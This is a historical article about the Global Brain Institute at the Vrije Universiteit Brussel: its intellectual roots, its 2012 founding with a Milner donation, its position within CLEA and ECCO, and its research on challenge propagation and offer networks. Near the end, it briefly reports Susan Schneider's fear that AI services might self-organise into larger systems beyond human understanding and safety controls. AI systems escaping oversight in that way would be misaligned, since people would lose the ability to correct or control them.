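# The Global Brain Institute at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel: founding, funding and institutional setting

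## The global brain idea and the Brussels groups that preceded the institute

The Global Brain Institute (GBI) was a research institute at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking university of Brussels. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen founded it in 2012 to study how people, computers and the Internet might come to function as one distributed intelligence. The founding donation came from the Yuri Milner Foundation, according to *Themes and research groups*, a web page of CLEA, the VUB centre that housed the institute. Heylighen had by then worked on the idea for more than fifteen years, and he and his colleagues wrote most of the public record of those years.

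### The idea and its sources

The global brain is the network of all people, computers and communication links on Earth, seen as one system that processes information as a brain does. *The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web, a site that Heylighen ran, adds that nobody controls this network and that its "thought" takes place across all its components. The network's ability to solve problems is called distributed intelligence because it arises from many interacting people and machines and does not reside in any one of them. CLEA uses the term for the combination of individual, collective and artificial intelligence.

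In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) started from the old picture of society as an organism, in which communication channels act as nerves carrying signals between organs. A telephone line joins one sender to one receiver, and a radio station joins one sender to many. The Internet joins many senders to many receivers through channels that cross, and computers at the crossings can combine what arrives before passing it on, so the network resembles a brain rather than a bundle of nerves. Heylighen and Bollen conceded that the rest of the analogy is weaker, since people are much less integrated than the cells of a body, and selfishness and competition hinder further integration.

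The idea of a global brain predates the Internet. In his historical review *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer, who held that society is an organism but did not attribute a brain to it. Spencer argued that consciousness is concentrated in one small part of a higher animal but spread throughout a society. Heylighen calls this tradition organicism. A second tradition, encyclopedism, grew out of the effort to collect all knowledge in one place. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of information science, imagined machinery that would record everything as it happened and let anyone consult it on a screen from an armchair. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he called a "world brain". The third tradition, emergentism, includes thinkers who expected a higher consciousness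 to appear. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a planetary layer of thought. In the early 1980s the British physicist Peter Russell updated Teilhard's philosophy and coined the expression "global brain" for it.

Heylighen argues that organicists overlook conflict, that encyclopedists trust too much in central planning, and that emergentists never explain how the new level would come about. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had pointed out that the world's population was approaching ten billion, which they took to be the number of neurons in a brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the accepted neuron count had risen to about 100 billion.

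Heylighen himself prefers the work of the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin, who coined the term "metasystem transition" for the step in which separate units come under a new, higher level of control, as single cells did in the first multicellular organisms. Such steps are rare because free riders can live off the cooperation of others. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that shared culture keeps free riders in check, because a free rider is usually alone and majorities press minorities to conform. But a majority can enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one, so the argument depends heavily on its second step, in which groups with cooperative rules outcompete the others. Heylighen also took part in the history he reviews. The review ends with the synthesis that he and his colleagues were building, and earlier thinkers appear largely as contributors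 to it.

### From physics to Principia Cybernetica

Heylighen was born in 1960 in Vilvoorde, near Brussels. He took his degree in mathematical physics at the VUB in 1982 and his doctorate in 1987, according to *F. Heylighen*, his own biographical sketch on Principia Cybernetica Web. His early research dealt with the foundations of quantum mechanics and relativity. In Heylighen and Wilson's *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation with an evolutionary biologist, he recalled choosing physics because it was the hardest subject on offer and he could teach himself the others. From the start, he distrusted the assumption that everything reduces to particles moving in space. He looked outside physics for an alternative and found systems theory, which treats cells, firms and societies alike as systems joined by inputs and outputs, and cybernetics, which adds that such systems can pursue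 goals.

That search led him to Turchin. The Soviet authorities had forced Turchin to emigrate in 1977, and in the United States he wanted several authors to build a single cybernetic philosophy. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn met Turchin in 1987 and suggested writing the philosophy as hypertext, with each concept linked to related ones. Joslyn began to publicise the plan on a mailing list in autumn 1989. Heylighen replied with detailed comments and became the third editor in spring 1990. The name Principia Cybernetica alludes to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to give mathematics a foundation.

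The project's lasting product was its website. Heylighen and his colleagues put a web server online at the VUB in July 1993, the first in Belgium according to Principia Cybernetica Web, and by 1998 it was handling some 8,000 requests a day. The Belgian National Fund for Scientific Research supported the work with several grants, including one that paid for a full-time assistant, Johan Bollen, who started in January 1994. Heylighen's home page, *Francis Heylighen*, as it stood in 2018, describes the project as essentially dormant since Turchin's death.

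### A web that learns from its use

By September 1994 the project had a first experimental "adaptive" hypertext, whose links changed with use. It addressed a practical problem with the early Web, which grew without becoming better organised because people added links by hand, using their own judgement. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, asked whether the links could be reorganised automatically from the paths that readers took.

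They built a small web of 150 pages, one for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts, and gave every possible link a small random strength. A visitor saw one word with the ten most strongly linked words below it, clicked on the one that seemed most closely related, and landed on that word's page to choose again. Each click changed the strengths. Suppose a visitor goes from "cat" to "mouse" and then to "cheese":

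- The links from "cat" to "mouse" and from "mouse" to "cheese" each gain 1 point, because the visitor used them.
- The link from "cat" to "cheese" gains 0.5, on the guess that words two steps apart have something to do with each other.
- The reverse links, such as "mouse" to "cat", gain 0.3. This rule applied only in the second of two experiments.

Links never lost points, so a poor guess like "cat" to "cheese" dropped down the list only when visitors passed it over and other links gained points. The principle comes from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, by which a connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession.

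Each experiment drew more than 600 volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists, who averaged about ten clicks each. The page for "mind" began with random neighbours such as "table", "order" and "party". After 4,200 clicks across the whole network, it listed "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". Most words had joined sensible clusters after only 2,500 clicks, although the network had 22,500 potential links. In the second experiment, Bollen and Heylighen identified nine groups of words, including groups for time and society and a very large one for cognition that held a third of all the clustered words.

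The experimenters recognised some of the weaknesses. Visitors tended to click whatever was near the top, so an early lead could reinforce itself. Traffic also became concentrated in a few popular clusters, leaving the other words poorly linked, although the reverse links reduced this problem in the second run. The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, which suggests that the random starting strengths did not determine the outcome, but the experimenters declined to treat two runs as proof.

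Heylighen and Bollen wanted the Web to "think" as well as learn, by means of a search technique called spreading activation. A query activates some pages, these pass part of their activation along their links, and the pages that collect the most are the answer. Someone whose dog keeps licking the mirror could find a document about animals touching glass, even if it contained none of the words in the query. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, a popular article from the same period, Heylighen reports a test on the 150-word network in which the program, given "control" and "society", produced "government". He judged that it played this kind of word-guessing game about as well as a person, but gave no scores.

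The experiments showed that simple rules, each looking at no more than two steps of a reader's path, can gather common word associations from strangers. They did not show whether the same rules could organise millions of documents. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the method is easy to run on one server but hard to run across many, because they would all need a shared protocol for exchanging and changing links. A central database of everyone's browsing would avoid this problem but would sacrifice the decentralisation that was the point of the idea. In a profile of Heylighen written in or after 2000, the American mathematician Ben Goertzel observed that even the Principia Cybernetica site did not yet reorganise itself based on its readers' behaviour.

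### The Global Brain Group

Goertzel, who had his own plans for a worldwide intelligent computer system, came into contact with Heylighen in 1996. The Global Brain Group dates from that year. Principia Cybernetica Web's newsletter *Sample Issue of 2-monthly PCP-news* (6 November 1996) reports that the group had started its discussions.

Accounts differ on who founded it, but joint founding is better supported. In his biographical sketch, Heylighen names only himself, and Goertzel's profile, *Francis Heylighen*, also credits him alone. But in his historical review, Heylighen writes that the two of them founded it together. The FAQ agrees and lists Heylighen as chair. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Organizations Associated with Principia Cybernetica*, which Heylighen wrote in 1999, also describes a joint founding. Goertzel's profile is weaker as independent evidence because its sentence about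 the founding matches the one in Heylighen's sketch almost word for word. It also gets a date wrong, placing Heylighen at CLEA from 1982, thirteen years before the centre existed.

At first the group admitted only scientists who had published serious work on the global brain. Goertzel counted about ten members and remembered them as "not particularly chatty". They included Turchin, Russell and Mayer-Kress, as well as the French futurologist Joël de Rosnay and the biologist Gregory Stock, both authors of books on humanity as a superorganism. The members later admitted others they approved, and the original members acted as a steering committee for the mailing list. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the group also aimed to be an authoritative body that could make itself heard when important decisions about the global brain came up.

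The group's first workshop took place at the VUB on 3–5 July 2001, chaired by Heylighen. The announcement, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), lists about twenty talks and limits attendance to thirty. The VUB and the Flemish research fund paid for the workshop. Its topics had to be systems that combined people and technology, showed brain-like abilities such as learning or decision-making, spread those abilities over many components, and had potentially global implications. The organisers hoped to agree on a definition of the global brain and to prepare a much bigger conference in Silicon Valley for the summer of 2002. They also included a question about the "institutionalization" of the group in the closing discussion, more than ten years before the GBI opened.

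Agreeing on a definition must have been difficult. In a piece on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Goertzel later recalled that his talk centred on powerful AI systems that would deliberately guide the intelligence of the world's computer networks. He and Heylighen found their views "largely overlapping yet significantly different". The FAQ shows this difference by contrasting AI, which aims at an independently intelligent system, with global brain research, which tries to amplify the intelligence that people already have, individually and collectively.

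### CLEA and ECCO

The Group was an international network. Heylighen's base at the university was the Centre Leo Apostel, or CLEA, which began in 1995 and merged with another VUB centre in 2024. Its founder, the Belgian philosopher and logician Leo Apostel, gave the VUB the money from the Solvay prize he had received for his life's work to create the centre. He died the same year. Diederik Aerts was the founding director. According to CLEA, Apostel wanted the centre to counteract ever narrower specialisation by joining the separate disciplines into one coherent worldview.

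This was close to what Principia Cybernetica wanted, but in his 1999 page on associated organisations, Heylighen says that CLEA was created independently of the project and had no particular leaning towards cybernetics, although it housed the project's European office and several of its researchers. He and Bollen gave CLEA as their address on both their 1996 papers. Heylighen was an associate director of the centre at about that time and a co-director by 2003. The centre also coordinated the research network that helped the Global Brain Group organise its 2001 workshop.

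Heylighen created the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO) in 2004 and directed it, although Complexity Explorer's directory entry, *Evolution, Complexity, and Cognition Group (ECCO)*, notes that its informal history goes back many years further. The group studied how organisation emerges and evolves, in any field from physics to the social sciences. ISSS's *Evolution, Complexity and COgnition (ECCO)* quotes the group's home page, which describes ECCO as part of CLEA, with members on four continents. In 2008 ECCO brought speakers from all four continents to Brussels for a half-day workshop on what their research implied for the future of humanity, which Heylighen opened as director. The blog web3.lu, in a post last updated in 2013, traces the GBI to the Global Brain Group and ECCO.

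## The 2012 founding, the Milner donation and the institute's place in the university

Heylighen named the institute's sponsor before the institute opened. On Friday 4 November 2011, he gave a seminar at the VUB updating his theory of the global brain. In the abstract sent with the invitation, *The Future Internet as a Global Brain*, he wrote that ECCO would "soon be launching" a Global Brain Institute thanks to "the sponsoring by the Internet investor Yuri Milner". The invitation gives no year, but 4 November fell on a Friday in 2011, and Heylighen cites a talk Milner had given that September. The abstract is the best single piece of evidence on both the founding and the funding because the founder wrote it at the time.

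### The founding date

The usual date for the founding is January 2012. *Global Brain Project* (web3.lu, 2013) gives this date but no source for the month. *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019), an editorial by the education scholar Michael Peters, gives only the year.

ECCO's seminar notices narrow down the date independently of either account. In early November 2011 the institute had not yet launched, and the programme for the rest of that year listed the philosopher Clément Vidal, later a GBI researcher, under ECCO. The following spring, in the notice for Kyriazis's talk *The Global Brain Facilitates Human Biological Immortality*, the organisers invited people to a joint series of ECCO and the GBI and linked to the institute's own website. The talk was set for Friday 13 April, a date that fits 2012. The institute therefore began work sometime in the five months between the two notices.

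The institute's working papers also support a founding date of 2012. Heylighen set out his vision for the institute in a 2011 paper in ECCO's series, and the GBI's own series starts with a paper numbered 2012-01.

January 2012 fits all of this, but the month depends on web3.lu. The university's annual report for 2011–2012, *Bouwen voor morgen* ("Building for tomorrow"), whose preface the rector signed in September 2012, does not mention the GBI, Heylighen or Milner. It covers a new centre for neuroscience, three new spin-off companies and a frog that three biologists had named after the university. A review of the year leaves out a great deal, so the omission is not evidence against a founding in January, but it leaves the month without official confirmation.

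### Milner and the Yalta talk

In 2011 Milner was a technology investor based in Moscow, little known to the general public. Chrystia Freeland, then global editor at large at Reuters, described him to newspaper readers that September in *The Advent of a Global Intelligence* (Freeland, 2011). She reported that Milner had put $200 million into Facebook in 2009 for a 1.96 per cent stake, which valued the company at about $10 billion. Many people thought the purchase crazy. He had also recognised early the potential of the games company Zynga and the discount site Groupon. In 2011 he entered the *Forbes* list of the rich with an estimated fortune of $1 billion.

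Freeland had heard Milner speak by video link from Singapore in the middle of that month, at an annual conference in Yalta hosted by the Ukrainian businessman Victor Pinchuk. She disclosed that she had moderated at the event, and Pinchuk's foundation reposted her column on its website. The Americans at the conference were gloomy about their stagnant economy and the Europeans about sovereign debt. Milner argued that the technological revolution mattered more and was only getting started.

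He noted that two billion people were online and expected the number to more than double within ten years. Five billion devices were also connected, and he predicted more than 20 billion by 2020. Artificial intelligence had already entered daily life through Amazon's book recommendations and Google's search. He ended with the global brain, which he admitted was "a bit of a futuristic picture". All these people and machines would interact so closely that they created an intelligence that "does not belong to any single human being or computer".

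This is close to Heylighen's idea of distributed intelligence. But the term "global brain" had been in use since the 1980s, and Milner could have come across it in many places. Freeland's column does not mention Heylighen, Brussels or a gift.

The talk shows that Milner publicly held the idea about seven weeks before Heylighen announced the sponsorship. Heylighen knew of the talk, since a transcript is one of the four references in his November abstract. How the two men came into contact is unknown. Seven weeks would be a short time to find a donor, agree on a gift and draft a research programme, so they may well have been in contact before Yalta. But this is a guess from the dates, and the gift could have followed quickly from the talk.

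### Who gave the money

In the later evidence, CLEA credits the Yuri Milner Foundation. CLEA calls the donation "substantial" on its page about global brain research and repeats the sentence word for word on the overview of its research that was online in November 2026, so the two pages amount to one statement. Some biographical accounts of Heylighen mention only a private sponsor, which is compatible with CLEA's account but adds nothing to it.

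Heylighen credited the donation to the investor Milner himself, while CLEA credits a foundation bearing his name. Milner may have promised the money and his foundation paid it, or Heylighen may have used the name his audience would recognise. The difference would matter to anyone looking for the payment in a foundation's accounts.

Both statements also come from the side that received the money, and CLEA's account is not independent of Heylighen's, because he later headed the centre. The Milner connection is still well supported. Heylighen named a living and very rich man as his sponsor in an open invitation, where a false claim would have been easy to expose, and CLEA has left the credit in place for years. Confirmation from Milner or his foundation would make the case stronger.

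### How much, and on what terms

No official figure for the gift has come to light, though CLEA described it as "substantial". The only number comes from *The Global Brain*, an undated discussion on scienceforums.net, where an anonymous user called Mrs Zeta wrote that a Russian billionaire "has just given 5 million to a university" to set up the first academic Global Brain Institute. The description fits Milner and the VUB, but the user named neither and gave no source. The user also gave no currency, and 5 million roubles would have been worth a small fraction of 5 million euros.

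In its published accounts, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel reported gifts and legacies to the whole university of €1,146,430.85 in the financial year 2011, down from €1,541,790.44 the year before. A gift of 5 million euros would have been more than four times the 2011 total, so the university cannot have entered the full sum under that heading that year. This rules out very little, because the accounts closed on 31 December 2011, probably before the institute opened, and the money could have arrived later or in instalments. The university might also have entered it as research income, a far larger part of the budget.

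The same annual report shows that the VUB was willing to publicize private funding. It names six insurance companies as backers of a new chair in ethical finance, and Philips as the backer of a chair on how lighting affects shoppers. None of the fifteen sponsored research chairs in the accompanying list is connected with the global brain, but the university presents the list as a selection, and the GBI was an institute, not a chair.

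The university's register of research projects is a more promising source. On Heylighen's profile page, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) lists the Principia Cybernetica project, which began in March 1993, under the reference GIFT78615. The prefix suggests that the VUB gives donated research money its own project number. If it did the same for the Milner gift, there should be an entry with a starting date. The profile shows five projects, none of them the GBI, but these are only part of Heylighen's record.

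CLEA's only statement about the terms of the donation is that it was meant "to promote this research". *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) thanks the GBI for financial support and declares that the funding body "had no influence on the content of the work", apart from support and encouragement in preparing and publishing it. The funding body here appears to be the GBI, and the acknowledgement does not name Milner. The declaration therefore covers only the institute's dealings with one paper, and does not show whether Milner or his foundation attached conditions to the original gift, such as a say in the research programme or regular reports.

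The acknowledgement is evidence that the institute could still pay for research more than three years after it opened, because the paper grew out of material presented at a conference in 2015. Either the gift was large enough to last that long, or it came in stages, or the institute had found other income by then. The length of the original grant is unknown.

### An institute inside a group inside a centre

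Accounts of where the GBI belonged in the university seem to conflict. CLEA writes that it created the institute "within the framework of CLEA". Heylighen's 2011 abstract named ECCO as the founder. A description of a 2020 book by Cadell Last, quoted on the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Global Brain Singularity*, places the GBI within ECCO and calls ECCO a department.

These statements are compatible if the units were nested. Since ECCO was part of CLEA, an institute inside ECCO was also inside CLEA. According to its own history, CLEA began as an interfaculty unit of the university. The institute would then have been three levels below the VUB.

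Peters gives a different account in his PESA Agora editorial. Citing the institute's website, he writes that the GBI was part of the Global Brain Group, and that the Group and ECCO together became part of CLEA. He has probably confused several relationships, since an institute with paid researchers at the VUB could hardly have been a subdivision of an international discussion group. The claim on web3.lu that the GBI "grew out of" the Group and ECCO is more plausible, because it concerns the origin of the institute's ideas and people, not its administration.

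The institute could look more prominent to outsiders than this position suggests. The World Economic Forum's short university profile, *Vrije Universiteit Brussel*, names only two of the VUB's many research units: an institute for high-energy physics and the GBI, which the Forum calls "an interdisciplinary research centre". It mentions neither CLEA nor ECCO.

### Shared people and a shared seminar

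In practice the GBI and ECCO were hard to tell apart. Heylighen directed both, and by June 2018 he was also about to take over CLEA, as he noted on his home page on Principia Cybernetica Web. They also shared researchers. Viktoras Veitas, for example, was a research assistant at the GBI, a doctoral student at the VUB and a member of ECCO at the same time, according to his entry on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

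People's listed affiliations changed after the founding, though they went on working in the same place. The seminar programme listed Heylighen as a member of ECCO in November 2011 and of the GBI in May 2013. Vidal's affiliation changed in the same way, though neither man had left ECCO. The new affiliation showed which project or funds a piece of work belonged to, and it gave the institute a visible staff.

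The overlap is clearest in the seminar series. The notice for Heylighen's talk on 17 May 2013, *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, advertised a single weekly series run by ECCO and the GBI. David Weinbaum signed it as "ECCO/GBI Seminar Coordinator", and the link to the full programme led to ECCO's website. Eight more talks were scheduled by mid-July, three of them by GBI researchers, including one by Evo Busseniers on simulating the global brain with the mathematical software MATLAB. The others ranged from collective emotions on the Internet to whether all gifted people are highly sensitive. A seminar devoted to the institute's own programme would probably not have included that last subject, so the GBI seems to have added its name and some of its speakers to a series that kept ECCO's wide range.

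The dates support this reading. The notice for *Global Consciousness*, a talk by the Vienna systems theorist Wolfgang Hofkirchner on 29 November 2013, calls the 2013–2014 season the tenth in the series. At one season a year, the first would have been in 2004–2005, just after Heylighen created ECCO and long before the GBI was founded. The notice names only ECCO as the host, although the talk was about the global brain and had been on the joint programme for 21 June under the same title. The organisers could thus drop the institute's name from the series without changing the speaker or the subject. It is unclear whether they did so by policy or out of habit.

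All this makes it unlikely that the GBI was a legal body separate from the university. A separate body would normally have its own statutes, board and accounts, and these descriptions include none of these. The institute had a name, a website, a series of working papers, at least one research assistant and research funding, but a funded programme within ECCO could have had all of those.

Its administrative status is less clear. The VUB may have formally recognised the GBI as a research unit, or Heylighen may have been free to call a donor-funded programme an institute. If the GBI was not a legal entity, another body, most likely the university, had to accept the Milner donation on its behalf, and any agreement on the amount, term and conditions would be in that body's files.

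## The institute's mission and the research it produced

The Global Brain Institute set out to use scientific methods to understand how people, software and machines were becoming ever more closely connected. It also hoped to foresee the promises and perils of that process. In his 2019 PESA Agora editorial, Michael Peters reproduced its four objectives, which were, in substance:

1. Develop a theory of the global brain that offers a long-term vision of the information society.
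2. Build a mathematical and simulation model of how the global brain develops.
3. Survey the most important developments in society and technology that affect it.
4. Investigate how these developments affect measures of "globally intelligent organization", such as education, democracy, peace, sustainability and well-being.

The institute contributed most to the first objective. Six of the ten publications on the global brain that CLEA calls representative appeared after the institute was founded, and they consist of theory, forecasts and proposals. Heylighen addressed the third objective in a 2016 book chapter on technologies for distributed intelligence and in a paper on the sharing economy, where he reviewed online platforms from email to ride-sharing. No regular survey of the field has been found.

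The institute achieved least on its fourth objective. Heylighen and his colleagues wrote a good deal about poverty, sustainability and governance, arguing that a global brain would bring improvements in these areas, but they did not measure whether it was doing so. The institute devoted much of its early work to the second objective, the model.

### The researchers

Heylighen, Evo Busseniers, Viktoras Veitas, Clément Vidal and David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) wrote the 2012 working paper that specified the model. Busseniers then programmed it. In May 2013, Vidal defended a doctoral thesis on the meaning of life "in a Cosmological Perspective", a subject not closely related to the institute's programme. Cadell Last applied the model to the future of governance and religion in a 2014 article, whose abstract appears in Social Science Space's *What is the “Global Brain”?* (2014). He wanted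 the article to start a discussion and asked readers for criticism.

Weinbaum and Veitas developed a theory called open-ended intelligence. They were more interested in how an agent with goals forms from the interactions of simpler parts than in the ability to reach given goals, which is how AI researchers often define intelligence. Weinbaum gave the keynote on this theory at the AGI Conference's *Workshop on Synthetic Cognitive Development and Integrated-Distributed Agency (IDA)*, a meeting for researchers on human-level AI. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) discussed the theory alongside books by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

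### Challenge propagation

The institute's model starts from the observation that an agent, such as a person or an organisation, can seldom deal with a whole problem alone, so it does what it can and passes on the rest. Heylighen called this challenge propagation and made it the subject of the institute's first working paper. In a later version, he explained that researchers had to shift their attention from the agent to the challenge and follow it through a group of any size. A reader's note from Athabasca University, *challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*, quotes him and compares the approach to memetics, the study of how ideas spread from mind to mind.

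Heylighen gave the definitions in the abstract of his May 2013 seminar. An agent's situation vector is a list of numbers describing some phenomenon as the agent experiences it now. Its need vector describes the situation it would like. The challenge is the difference between them:

challenge = situation − need

A negative number means a shortage, which is a problem, while a positive number means a surplus, which may be an opportunity for another agent. The agent uses its abilities to reduce the challenge, gains some benefit from doing so, and sends what is left along its links to other agents. Each link has a direction and a weight, and the weight increases when agents benefit from the challenges that travel along the link. Links that do not help grow weaker and eventually disappear.

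In this illustration with invented numbers, Anna, Ben and Chloe share a storm-damaged house. They score the roof at 2 out of 10 and the wiring at 5, and they all want the roof at 8 and the wiring at 9.

| Step | Situation (roof, wiring) | Challenge left | Benefit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the storm | (2, 5) | (−6, −4) | – |
| Anna patches the roof | (3, 5) | (−5, −4) | 1 |
| Ben repairs the roof | (8, 5) | (0, −4) | 5 |
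| Chloe repairs the wiring | (8, 8) | (0, −1) | 3 |

The challenge stops there because nobody thinks the last point of wiring is worth the effort. Suppose every link starts with a weight of 0.5 and gains 0.02 for each point of benefit the receiver gets. Anna's link to Ben rises to 0.60, and Ben's link to Chloe rises to 0.56. After the next storm, Anna will be more likely to turn to Ben first. Over many rounds, the network should get better at sending problems to the people who can solve them, which is what Heylighen meant by growing distributed intelligence.

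The rule resembles the one in the web experiments of the 1990s, but links in those experiments gained points from clicks and never lost any. Benefit is a better guide than clicks to whether a link is useful, but it is much harder to observe. In the illustration, a point of roof is worth the same as a point of wiring, and any version of the model that rewards links by total benefit also needs a relative value for each need.

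### What the simulation found

A week after Heylighen's seminar, Busseniers presented the program in *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB* (2013). Users could choose different "styles" of processing challenges, sending them on and updating the network. They could also set parameters such as the share of challenges that agents passed on and the links' learning rate. Busseniers first changed one parameter at a time to test the group's hypotheses, then explored combinations. The main measure was the increase in the network's distributed intelligence. Busseniers also examined the shape of the network that emerged and which kinds of agent connected to each other.

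The results promised in the abstract do not appear there, and no figures from the simulation have come to light elsewhere. Two years later, in the abstract for his keynote at a Vienna conference, Heylighen wrote that the institute "is developing" a large-scale simulation, much as he had in 2014. The second objective therefore seems to have produced a specification and a working program, but no published test of the theory.

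The rule strengthens links that have already brought benefit, so some improvement is almost inevitable, and even a good result would have needed careful interpretation. The informative findings would have been the size of the improvement, which settings prevented it and whether a few agents ended up with most of the links. To learn whether the real Internet behaves this way, the researchers would also have needed data about real people.

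### The offer network

From 2015 the institute put more of its effort into a practical proposal. Goertzel had suggested an "offer network", an economy without money in which software would match what people offer with what they need. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen combined this with challenge propagation, treating an offer as an opportunity and a demand as a problem. Like CLEA, he credited the Yuri Milner Foundation with the funding.

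Ordinary barter works badly because two people must each want what the other has. Goertzel's solution was to record every proposed exchange as a rule, "if I receive A, I will give B", and let software search for closed loops. If Anna wants what Ben has, Ben wants what Chloe has and Chloe wants what Anna has, all three can trade even though no two of them could barter directly.

Heylighen's main example is a party whose host wants live piano music. This requires a pianist, a piano and somebody playing, so the software splits the request into smaller ones and works backwards. It searches for classically trained pianists and ranks them by reputation, distance and friendship with the other guests. One guest has a piano to lend, but moving it requires a truck. Another guest has a truck and will drive it if someone helps with the lifting. Once the software finds a helper, the party has live music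 without anyone paying for it.

Heylighen objected that money reduces many kinds of value to one number, that people can accumulate it without limit, and that the market ignores the needs of anyone who has none. He proposed to replace it partly with reputation, as in small communities where people give freely and remember who never gives back. Software would calculate each person's reputation from other people's judgements, giving more weight to those of people with high reputations. This could recreate the problem he wanted to solve, because people with high reputations could favour each other, just as the rich can use money to make more money. Heylighen expected the system to be more balanced and harder to corrupt than a central authority, but he had not tested it.

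He wrote that an offer network was "at present little more than a promising idea" and that a full version would probably take decades. Every offer and request would need a description precise enough for a computer to process, and the descriptions would have to cover anything that anyone on Earth might want. He planned to begin with small local experiments with Goertzel's group.

The institute held a workshop on the idea at the VUB on 4 December 2015. The programme, *Offer Networks* (Global Brain Institute, 2015), lists Heylighen, Last, Veitas and Goertzel among the speakers, and a closing discussion of how to build the system together. In *The Offer Network Protocol* (2016), the abstract of a seminar that April, Heylighen gave the rules a standard form, A: X → Y, meaning that agent A will offer Y but first needs X. He then used a method from Chemical Organization Theory, which treats such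 rules like chemical reactions and looks for self-sustaining sets. The journal article published that December, also called *The offer network protocol* (2016), describes the goal as finding networks in which every resource that someone consumes is also one that someone produces. Waste would also count as an offer, so grape seeds left over from winemaking, for instance, could go to a maker of cooking oil.

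Others carried out the tests on record. Zar Goertzel simulated an offer network for a 2017 master's thesis in Copenhagen, which zariuq summarised online in *offer-network-thesis*. In runs of 100 to 35,000 pairs of offers and requests, the program matched about a third of the pairs. Exchanges between only two people did very badly, which supports the case for longer loops. One weakness was that the program could propose a match again after a user had refused it.

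SingularityNET is a project to build a decentralised marketplace for AI services. Its *Offer Network* (2018) describes the project's software as a continuation of the work summarised at the 2015 Brussels workshop. One function in the code bears Veitas's name, which suggests that he contributed to it. In *Experiment #1*, the programmers hid a chain of matching offers and requests in an artificial network and added one agent whose exchange would close the chain into a loop. Over 1,554 simulations, they compared a central search, which had access to the whole network, with local searches in which each agent searched only a limited number of steps away.

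Local search often missed the loop when agents were connected at random, unless it reached very far. It found the loop reliably in compact networks, where no agent was more than about ten steps from any other, provided it could reach that far. It was slightly faster than central search when the network had few links between similar items, but slower when there were more than about a million such links. The programmers still concluded that central search would be unworkable for the very large networks they had in mind. They were extrapolating, because the runs they plotted to show central search slowing down had at most 800 agents.

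These experiments involved no real people or goods. SingularityNET's *Implementation* lists a working exchange network only as a long-term goal. There is no known record of the local trials that Heylighen planned, so the offer network seems not to have progressed beyond a design, a protocol on paper and simulations by other groups.

### The Vienna track and the special issue

The institute's largest public event was in Vienna in June 2015. The International Society for Information Studies' call for papers, *The Global Brain and the Future Information Society*, shows that it was one track of a larger summit at the Vienna University of Technology, though CLEA describes it as a conference. Weinbaum organised the track and Mixel Kiemen, also of the VUB, chaired it. The track consisted of Heylighen's keynote, a session of papers and a free discussion. The topics offered included distributed democracy,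 privacy and smart electricity grids.

Eight of the sixteen members of the scientific committee gave the VUB as their affiliation, and two others, Johan Bollen and Cliff Joslyn, had worked with Heylighen on Principia Cybernetica. The committee chose the talks from one-page abstracts, so people close to the institute largely decided who would speak. Some speakers also came from the institute. *Planetary Multi-Personal Transcendence* (Last, 2015), a paper on the global brain, appeared in the proceedings.

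The organisers invited the speakers to submit full papers to a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, where the journal's own peer review gave the institute's ideas a more independent check. The issue appeared in January 2017 with an introduction by Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017), *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*. Marta Lenartowicz was at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków when she joined the Vienna committee. The contributors covered political, economic and philosophical aspects of the global brain, and the editors hoped to help guide society towards a sustainable future with room for diversity.

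### A superintelligence spread across people and machines

In a 2014 book chapter, *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen made a forecast about the "Singularity", the idea that technology will set off an explosion of intelligence. According to the abstract on the P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he argued that the resulting superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and their machines, connected through the Internet, rather than contained in a single AI system.

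In his Vienna keynote the following year, Heylighen expected this to happen within the next few decades. The network would, in a practical sense, know everything, be everywhere, be able to do anything and be wholly good, four attributes traditionally given to God. He acknowledged many dangers along the way but offered the scenario to balance predictions of doom, including fears of superintelligent robots. He thought those predictions overlooked both the promises and the limits of self-organisation.

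This was a forecast. The institute's challenge propagation model assumes that every agent has limited abilities and needs the others. If that remains true, intelligence will stay distributed, but the model cannot rule out that a single AI system will outgrow the rest.

The claim that the network would be good is weaker still. In the model, a link grows stronger when the agents that use it benefit. Harm to an outsider has no effect on the link unless it comes back into the network as a new challenge. Heylighen made the same complaint about markets, where a factory owner and a landowner can make a deal that benefits them both but exposes the neighbours to noise. He hoped that reputation would correct this in an offer network, but that depends on how well the reputation system works.

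In lectures in Lisbon in June 2024, the philosopher Susan Schneider gave a similar but darker account. She argued that many people were becoming nodes in a global brain network, and she feared that AI services from different companies might organise themselves into larger systems that nobody understands and that existing safety techniques cannot control.

### Peters's objection

Peters also found ownership missing from the idea of the global brain. In his 2019 editorial he called the idea attractive but incomplete, because it left out political economy. He adopted the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's view that a communication system has three layers: content, code and physical infrastructure. People can share content freely while a few companies control the other two.

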